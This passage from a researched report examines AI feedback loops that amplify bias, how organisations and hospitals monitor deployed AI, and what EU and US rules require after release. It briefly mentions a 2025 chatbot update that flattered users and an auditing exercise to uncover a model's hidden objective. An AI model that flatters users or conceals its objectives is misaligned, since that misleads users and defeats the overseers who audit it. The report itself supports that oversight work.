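A simple calculation shows why. Suppose developers want to learn one average from their data, and each batch adds one unit of random error, measured as variance. The first batch is real, and a model fitted to the data so far generates each later one. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up to 100 units after 100 batches. If the developers keep everything, batch *k* makes up only 1/*k* of the collection, so its error counts with a weight of 1/*k*. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so the total is

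1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100² ≈ 1.63

It never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many batches follow. A rare text in the original data also stays in the collection permanently.

The generated data still does limited damage, since a model fitted to the real batch alone would have a smaller error, 1 unit in this example. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes the same drawback, citing research in which accumulating large amounts of generated data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. It also cites a method that avoids collapse by mixing the real data with output from only the newest model, provided the generated share is small. Adding new real data in every round also prevents collapse, according to research cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

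### Less variety or more bias?

A model can lose variety without becoming more biased. For example, if it writes the same biography for every nurse, except that half are men and half are women, the biographies have almost no variety and no gender gap.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose 80% of the nurses in the training text are women, odds of 4 to 1, and a single token determines whether a new biography of a nurse is about a woman. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula given earlier squares the odds to 16 to 1, so 94% of the nurses in the generated text are women. If another model is trained on this text and generates at the same temperature, the odds rise to 256 to 1, and 99.6% of its nurses are women. The biographies could still differ in every other respect.

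Taori and Hashimoto studied this kind of bias in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), and Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot put their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, "Training on synthetic data amplifies bias". In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on generated biographies for five rounds. In some runs, the model continued biographies from their first 30 tokens, so people had written about half of the text. In others, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

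For each profession, the researchers measured the gap between how well the model recognised it from men's biographies and from women's, then combined the gaps into one score. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Training | Gender gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only (the start) | 13.2 | 42% |
| *Same model trained further each round* | | |
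| Continued biographies | 19.4 | 32% |
| Whole biographies | 13.5 | 25% |
| *Training restarted from the same point each round* | | |
| Continued biographies | 17.9 | 39% |
| Whole biographies | 18.9 | 37% |

In the first set-up, the gap mostly followed existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, while the variety of its vocabulary changed little. With whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level, as the model's general knowledge declined to the level of guessing. A model can therefore become nearly useless without ending up more biased. In the last row, the gap grew by more than 40% while the model named professions slightly more accurately than at the start, which is the best evidence that bias can grow without a loss of accuracy.

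Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual warning signs appear. This holds for the first round with continued biographies, when the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 and the MMLU score barely moved. By the fourth round, though, when the gap peaked at 20.4, the MMLU score had fallen to 34%, which any developer would notice. They also note that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is usually easy to predict.

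The gap sometimes moved by four points from one round to the next, so small differences between the rows mean little. The model is also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They filter it or ask people which of several answers is better. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left such filtering to future work. Ferbach and colleagues studied it in a 2024 paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

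Training a model on answers that people prefer can magnify a bias, depending on whose preferences they are. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a formal style and half in a casual one. Raters see two random answers at a time and keep one, and if the styles differ, they choose the formal answer 55% of the time. Each new model learns only from the answers raters kept from the previous one. The formal share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, 62% after five and 73% after ten. Every answer may be good, and raters may hardly notice their preference, but the casual style slowly disappears. If raters slightly prefer answers that fit a stereotype, those answers become more common in the same way.

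Filtering could also counteract a bias, for example if a developer keeps equal numbers of men and women among the generated nurses. Proskurina and colleagues used no such filter and say one might change their results substantially.

### How close are these loops to real use?

Most of the laboratory studies gave people one adviser with a strong, constant bias. Outside the laboratory, a doctor might ask a colleague or order another test, and these sources may err in different directions. A second chatbot is less of a safeguard if it learned from similar text. Experienced professionals may also resist bad advice better than paid online participants, although they may have less time to think about it. The experiments show that people can absorb a system's bias within an hour, but these short studies are a poor guide to how much a radiologist would absorb in a year.

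Involving people may slow bias amplification. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which members of a network revised one another's stories. The stories lost diversity in AI-only networks, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

For models, complete replacement of the real data is a worst case. Large developers can keep their old collections, filter new text and buy fresh human writing, so a sudden general collapse is unlikely. Slower growth in social bias is harder to rule out. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, bias grew even when people had written about half of every biography. Keeping rare cases in the data does not stop a common stereotype from becoming more common. The greatest risk may be in narrow uses. For example, a company that repeatedly retrains a support assistant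 on the assistant's recent replies, and deletes the older human ones, comes close to the complete replacement tested in the laboratory.

### What a monitor would have to record

A hospital that stores only its doctors' final decisions cannot tell whether they are picking up an AI's bias. Suppose doctors agreed with the AI on 85% of scans last year and 92% this year. The AI may have improved, or the doctors may have adopted its mistakes. To tell the difference, the hospital needs each doctor's judgement from before they saw the AI's answer, the AI's answer and version, the final decision and, where possible, the correct diagnosis. It also needs some cases or doctors without the AI for comparison, because the doctors' judgement might have changed anyway.

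Detecting a rise from 50% to 56% takes roughly 1,080 first judgements per period, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. That rise is about the average shift among the people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's network. The real number is higher, because judgements by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

To detect the loop that runs through training, a developer has to record whether each text came from a person, a model (and which version) or a person editing a model's draft. The developer should also count rare topics and measure errors by group in every round of training. The test set must consist of human-made examples that stay the same from round to round. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users give feedback only on items the system recommended, so adding that feedback to the test data biases the test as well.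 The review also notes that tests on fixed data can find a bias but miss its growth, which becomes visible only in live use or a simulation of it.

A wider gender gap after retraining could come from new human text rather than AI-generated text. To find out, the developer can train a second model on the same data without the generated text and compare the two. A deployer that rents a model cannot do this, because only the provider has the training data. The provider may not be able to either if it collected the text from the web, where much AI-written text is unlabeled.

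## What do organisations monitor in practice, and what do they miss?

The feedback between people and AI systems gets little attention. One participant at a 2025 NIST workshop said it is something "we're not thinking about enough". The workshop was one of three behind the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. The first two included 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and the third included 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the workshop remarks and extracts from the papers by theme.

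This gave them six kinds of monitoring. The table applies each to an invented assistant that drafts a hospital's replies to patients.

| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of a random sample of drafts that a doctor finds wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Seconds per draft and hours of downtime |
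| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of wrong drafts that staff correct before sending |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Share of planted malicious messages that extract another patient's data |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Number of drafts that staff sent without the required review |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Change in waiting times for patients who speak little English |

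Many participants lacked the basics for the first row. If a team didn't measure the share of wrong drafts at release, it can't tell whether a rate of 6% today is an improvement or a decline. It also needs a threshold at which somebody has to act, and correct answers to check the drafts against, which often come late or never.

Logs can also be scattered and incomplete. One draft may pass through the hospital's records software, a cloud host and a model provider, each with its own log, so reconstructing how a bad answer was produced means matching all three. The employer's logs miss some use entirely because staff put questions to chatbots through personal accounts. User feedback is of limited help, since most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who reply tend to be unhappy. Participants also disagreed about who should monitor. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

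Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common these problems are. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, although participants could choose more than one role.

### What the literature covers

Two literature reviews from 2026 found similar weaknesses, but they counted publications, not organisations. Naveed and colleagues divided a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application where people use the results. None of their 94 sources covered monitoring of all five layers, and only eight covered four. A team that monitors only the model can see that its answers have got worse but miss that a data feed caused it.

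They also counted how many sources reported each problem and how many offered something that addressed at least part of it.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real drift from noise | 9 | 18 |
| Turning a monitor's output into action | 8 | 30 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Missing correct answers | 15 | 8 |
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
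| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |

Drift detection has twice as many proposed solutions as complaints, while ownership and skills have three times as many complaints as solutions. One reason is probably that a company can sell a drift detector but not a decision about who is in charge. The counts also reflect who wrote the 94 sources. Thirty-nine are websites for monitoring tools, and vendors have more reason to advertise a solution than to describe a problem.

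Only two sources monitored concept drift by name. This count understates how often it is monitored, because a team that compares predictions with outcomes will notice concept drift whatever it calls the check.

Nirujan and colleagues found that the 44 studies they reviewed seldom connected a warning from a live system to the person accountable for it, and that few had concrete ways of assigning responsibility. The studies say a lot about auditing, whereas Rao and colleagues found relatively little about compliance, probably because Nirujan and colleagues searched for words such as "audit". Selecting the studies also involved much judgement. When two reviewers first assessed the full papers, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion.

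### How many hospitals check their models?

US hospitals provide much better evidence on what share of organisations check their systems. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for tasks such as estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Those hospitals described their checks as follows.

| Check | Done for at least some models | Done for all or most models | Don't know |
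|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first and last columns add up to between 95% and 97%, so very few hospitals reported doing no checks. But at nearly one in five hospitals, the person chosen as most knowledgeable about its IT did not know whether anyone monitored the models after launch.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the same survey and found that the share of hospitals checking all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% the year before to 71%, and for bias from 45% to 57%. The share unsure who had developed their models also rose, from 1% to 17%, though a change in the questionnaire may explain some of that increase. If the increase is real, many hospitals would not know whom to contact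 about a fault.

These figures are a poor guide to the quality of the checks. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents reported the proportion of models evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. A hospital that reviews every alert each month and one that looked at a chart once could both count as monitoring. Only about half of hospitals replied, and the analysts adjusted for size and location but could not adjust for how seriously a hospital takes AI.

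The figures are also ageing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI. The figure for 2024 was 32%, though it may cover only tools built into patient-records software. The most common use is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The paper does not report how many hospitals check these tools, so the 2024 rates of checking may not apply to them. Errors in consultation notes are also harder to count than missed cases of sepsis.

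Other surveys suggest that many hospitals are poorly equipped for this work. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-generated software in health care, cites a 2025 survey in which only 22% of 650 hospital leaders were confident they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days. This is compatible with the 79% who monitor at least some models, because a hospital can track an alert rate without recording which version of a model produced each alert. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders described by Advisory Board (2025), 80% found it hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance. The median hospital in that survey allotted 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety.

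Hospitals may soon have more reason to improve their monitoring. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification that covers it, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

### How large developers release changes

AI laboratories and large software companies usually combine several methods, because each detects different faults.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets a change first. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day and 1% of its users get a new version, which produces 10,000 replies a day. If people normally click thumbs-down on 2% of replies and the new version raises this to 2.2%, detecting the increase takes about 81,000 replies from each version, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The new version takes about eight days to produce that many. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 has only about a 55%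 chance of occurring even once in that time. A staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches, but it can easily miss rare faults. It also misses faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

In parallel running, the old and new versions process the same cases, but people see only the old version's results. With the Epic sepsis model, the roles were reversed, and the first version ran silently beside its successor. For yes-or-no decisions, parallel running reduces the number of cases that need checking. Suppose two fraud models judge 10,000 payments and disagree on 200. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so investigators need to check only the 200. If the new model is right on 120 of them and the old one on 80, the new model makes 40 fewer mistakes, or 0.4 percentage points. The check does not give either model's total error rate,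 since both may have missed the same frauds. It also does not show how staff would react to the new model. With a chatbot, parallel running works for single replies but not for whole conversations, because the user's next message responds to the reply they saw.

After release, companies can keep running fixed tests on the live service, as Anthropic promised to do after its 2025 bugs. They also read users' reports and analyse how people use the product. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, finds patterns across many conversations, though Rao and colleagues note that it cannot show for certain what a user intended.

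Outsiders can check only part of this.

| Practice | What the company can learn | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Whether complaints or errors rise in the first group | Very little, because users seldom know which version they have |
| Parallel running | Where the old and new versions disagree | Nothing, unless the company publishes the comparison |
| Continuous evaluation | Whether test scores change | Scores on the outsider's own tests of the public service |
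| User reports | Which problems people notice | Public complaints, but not how many users had no problem |
| Usage analysis | What people use the system for | Published totals, but not the conversations behind them |

When Anthropic and OpenAI explained their faults, both gave dates and causes, and Anthropic also gave the share of requests affected by one of its 2025 bugs. Customers could compare the dates with their own records, but they had to take the internal test results on trust. They also have to take many claims about monitoring products on trust. For example, Naveed and colleagues mention that Sentry, which sells a monitoring product, reports that engineers at Anthropic resolved incidents 20% to 30% faster, but gives no formal evaluation.

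### Following one alarm through a hospital

Detecting a fault is often the quickest part of dealing with it. Suppose a hospital rents a sepsis model. On 1 March its laboratory installs a new blood analyser that reads slightly high, and the model begins to flag 12% of patients instead of 8%.

1. On 7 March, a weekly report marks the rise as unusual. Without a baseline, the alarm would end here.
2. The report goes to a data analyst who has received 11 other warnings that week and opens this one on 10 March.
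3. The analyst sees that blood readings have risen but cannot tell whether patients are sicker. The laboratory knows about the new analyser but not that a model uses its readings. The two work it out on 17 March.
4. The analyst asks the supplier how strongly the model depends on those readings. The supplier answers on 28 March.
5. The analyst has no authority to switch off the alerts. The committee that does have it meets on 7 April.

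The hospital takes 37 days to act, and the software accounts for six of them. A better drift detector could save a few days at most. A list of the systems that use each laboratory reading could have prevented the fault, because the laboratory would have warned the analyst before installing the machine.

Real hospitals often divide responsibility in ways that could cause such delays. ASTP/ONC found that 74% of hospitals had more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter had four. Two thirds named a special committee, while only 41% named IT staff, who may be the first to see a technical warning. Several bodies can catch one another's mistakes, but each may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

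The people who use the system may notice a problem first, as the Michigan nurses did with the sepsis alerts in 2020. A hospital can respond faster if it decides before launch that a senior doctor on duty may suspend the alerts and that the committee will review the decision within a few days. A doctor might suspend a useful system after an ordinary run of false alarms, so the hospital also needs rules for when nurses return to their usual checks and who turns the alerts back on.

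### What the supplier and the customer each know

Step 4 was slow because neither side had all the evidence. The supplier knows how it built the model, what data it used and what it has changed. The hospital knows which patients it treated, what its staff did after each alert and who developed sepsis. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. Rao and colleagues also describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

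Individual customers also have too few cases to detect a decline in performance. Suppose a sepsis model used to catch 60% of cases and now catches 50%. Detecting this takes about 384 patients with sepsis from before the change and as many from after it. A hospital with 20 such patients a month would need about 19 months to collect either group. If 50 hospitals of that size reported to the supplier, it would have enough in about 12 days. The hospitals would have to define sepsis the same way, and the supplier would still have to check each one separately, because an average over 50 hospitals can hide a failure at one.

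Each hospital could send four monthly totals instead of patient records: patients with sepsis who had an alert, patients with sepsis who did not, and the same two counts for patients without sepsis. These totals reveal far less about individuals, though a very small one can still identify a patient. The supplier may be less keen on the exchange, because figures that show its product failing could reduce its sales. Participants at the NIST workshops complained that companies lack incentives to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. A customer has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask for notice of changes, access to logs and a contact person who must answer within a set time.

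### When more monitoring is worth it

Cost is a weaker objection to expert review for large deployers than for small ones. Experts need to check 1,000 random replies to estimate an error rate of about 4% to within 1.2 percentage points, whether the service produces a hundred thousand replies a month or a hundred million. At five minutes each, that takes 83 hours. A large company can easily afford this, but a small hospital may not have 1,000 cases. In the survey described by Advisory Board, small hospitals devoted 2.3% of their budgets to AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems.

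Only eight of Naveed and colleagues' sources mention cost, but the problem may be underreported because organisations that find monitoring too expensive are unlikely to publish papers about it. NIST's participants raised cost repeatedly, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for any check that needs a person.

Privacy limits what companies can monitor, however large their budget. To judge whether a chatbot's medical advice was right, someone usually has to read the question, which may contain things the user has told nobody else. Software that removes names and addresses does not solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research in which such software mostly failed to recognise sensitive subjects such as sexual stories. Summaries of many conversations protect users better, but they can omit a single dangerous reply. Companies can ask users for permission to read particular conversations.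 However, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the sample is useful for finding faults but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

Adding monitors can also make people less likely to react to the right alarm. Suppose a team runs 50 monitors, each of which raises one false alarm a month, and the system has two real faults a year. The team gets 600 false alarms a year, so about one alarm in 300 is real, and people will soon stop investigating them carefully. If ten of the monitors would have caught both faults, switching off the other 40 removes 480 false alarms a year and the team still catches both faults. A team can find out which ten only if it records whether each alarm turned out to be a real fault.

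The workshop participants also warned about the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. Response times and input statistics are collected automatically, so they fill the dashboards, while finding out whether patients did better takes months of work. A measure can become even less informative once managers set a target for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward a team for having few open alarms, the team can comply most quickly by raising the alarm thresholds.

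There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring makes systems safer or more useful. Most of the evaluations that Naveed and colleagues found tested whether a monitor detects known faults or how fast it runs, and very few measured the effect on staff or on an organisation's results. The case for monitoring rests mainly on the faults that went unnoticed without it. Those faults are a good argument for checking some real cases against the truth and giving someone the power to act on the result, but a much weaker one for buying another dashboard.

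## What does the law require once a system is in service?

Legal rules on monitoring differ in who must monitor a system, what they must measure, what they must report and who checks that they comply. The table compares the main regimes in the European Union and the United States.

| Regime | Who must monitor | What they must measure | What they must report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Providers and deployers | Performance and continued compliance | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
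| US banking guidance | Banks, mainly large ones, though the guidance is not binding | Whether models perform as expected | Nothing specific | Bank examiners |
| US federal agencies | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Performance and harmful effects | An inventory of uses | The agency itself and the White House budget office |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the largest AI models | Mainly risks of catastrophe | Critical safety incidents | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

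### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers the widest range of systems, but its monitoring duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Software that judges people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A bank will therefore have duties for its credit model that it does not have for its fraud model, although both can drift in the same ways.

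A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden fault but not to measure a credit model's accuracy, because defaults can take years to appear. The Act does not require the log to include the correct answer. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, so they may have to keep them for longer.

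Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider's main duty after release is to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no error rate, sample size or frequency of checks.

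In practice, the provider largely sets its own standard. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction to include a system no longer achieving the performance stated in its technical documentation. A credit model whose AUC falls to 0.70 has therefore malfunctioned if the provider stated 0.75, but not if it stated 0.68.

The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for it, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, removed its power to do so. The Commission must now publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. The article does not specify whether providers must use the template, but the preamble describes it as voluntary. This lets providers fit the plan to their organisation, but providers of similar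 systems may measure different things.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". A hospital would struggle to suspend use promptly if only a committee that met monthly could switch off an alert.

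The deployer's monitoring depends heavily on the system's instructions for use. If they do not mention comparing errors between groups, Article 26 gives the deployer no specific duty to do so. Banks that deploy a system meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance before release. After release, national authorities enforce the Act, except that the Commission's AI Office enforces it for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, but Article 72 does not require providers to send them monitoring results regularly.

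### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

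The Omnibus postponed the sections that define high-risk systems, set the requirements for them and list deployers' duties, but not the chapter on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, because until the postponed sections apply, no system is legally high-risk and there are no requirements for the monitoring to check. The later dates are the more plausible start for all these duties.

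Systems already in use may remain exempt for much longer. If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A system qualifies for this exemption if at least one unit of the same type and model was on the market before that date. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for ten years without these duties, provided the design does not change significantly.

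Drift does not end the exemption, because it can occur without any change to the design. The exemption therefore favours models that nobody updates, which are especially likely to be out of date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Permission to check for bias

A company in Europe needs legal permission to use sensitive data such as ethnicity, even to check for bias. The original AI Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. In the final text of the Omnibus, a new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

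The new article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the policing and lending loops described earlier. But it provides that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so a deployer that never checks does not breach Article 4a.

To use sensitive data to correct bias, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, may not pass them to anybody else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they suit a single audit better than continuous monitoring. A bank that corrects a gap and deletes the data will need to collect new data to find out whether the gap has returned. It also cannot send data on its customers' ethnicity to the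 company that built the model, although it could calculate error rates itself and share those.

### Why incident reports miss slow decline

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

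A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement, such as one that harms people in several countries. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

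These deadlines can speed up the response to a known fault but do little to uncover new ones, because the 15 days start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

When a model's performance declines, even an attentive provider may find no single incident to report. Suppose a model that warns of power-grid failures used to miss 8 of every 20 dangerous faults and now misses 10. Engineers can see the decline only in the miss rate, because they cannot tell which two of the ten missed faults the model would have caught before. The Commission's draft guidance counts a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. For any one of the ten misses, the chance that the decline was to blame is only one in five.

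The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not serious in themselves. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent requirement. For AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law and leaves other harms to the device rules.

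The threshold for reporting is also uncertain. The Commission's draft lists "significant drops in accuracy" as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but a drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms. Under the draft, infringements of fundamental rights count only if they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about when an incident becomes serious. A narrow threshold protects authorities from thousands of trivial reports, but makes the reports a poor source of information about gradual change.

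### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American banks have had guidance on monitoring models for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

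The new guidance covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes deterministic, rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. This roughly matches the distinction between learning systems and ordinary programs.

Under SR 26-2, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks should also do outcomes analysis, comparing the model's outputs with what happened. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. How often a bank checks depends on the model and on how much the bank relies on it. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

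This is closer to good statistical practice than anything in Article 72, because it explicitly includes comparing predictions with real outcomes. But it has much less legal force, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on outcomes analysis, but could act if the bank's neglect made its lending unsafe.

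The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article argues that examiners will ask banks similar questions under SR 26-2, whatever the document's label. That may be right for risks that threaten a bank's finances, but the explicit promise not to criticise non-compliance still gives a bank a better defence if it monitors less.

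### Why the guidance leaves out generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as chatbots. The regulators' stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for them.

The American Banker article accepts that rules for older statistical models fit language models badly and were slowing their careful use, but it criticizes regulators for removing the old framework without replacing it. It warns especially about networks of agents, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

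Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests, which might be obsolete within a year, but a weaker reason to exclude a technology from guidance that prescribes no tests. A bank can check whether a chatbot's answers are true, set its own threshold for errors and decide what to do if they exceed it, as it does for a credit model.

The exclusion also means that the guidance can cover one model in a system but not another. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read incomes from payslips and a statistical model to calculate credit scores. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model. If an update makes the language model misread more payslips, the bank may first notice worse credit scores, although a good check on input quality would reveal the cause sooner.

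When the regulators issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments but would not create any monitoring duties. Any new guidance would have to be issued separately.

### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the AI rules for most federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely impact and then monitor it for poor performance and harmful effects. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting in which people use it, which is close to a description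 of drift.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a high-impact system does not follow them, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Under the memorandum, each agency chooses its own measures and thresholds and does most of the checking itself.

A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a vendor's system after purchase. Such terms could prevent delays like the 11-day wait for the supplier in the hospital example.

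Purchasing policies can fail to explain such duties clearly. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI project through the documents that govern software purchases at the US Department of Defense. The core instructions gave little or no guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but staff had to find and interpret them. The study analysed policies, so it does not show how real purchasing teams cope.

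### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest and most capable AI models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

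New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

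Annual audits are the strongest outside check in any of these regimes, but the laws target catastrophic failures. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that invents 6% of its answers instead of 4% falls far below that threshold. The faults that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2025 probably do too, although they affected many users.

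### A credit model that fails one group

Suppose a European bank buys a credit-scoring model and receives 100,000 applications a year. Five thousand come from an ethnic minority, and 4,600 of those applicants would repay. At first, the model rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in every group. Then a credit bureau changes how it records foreign addresses, and the model starts to reject 20% of creditworthy applicants from the minority. The bank now turns away 460 more people a year who would have repaid.

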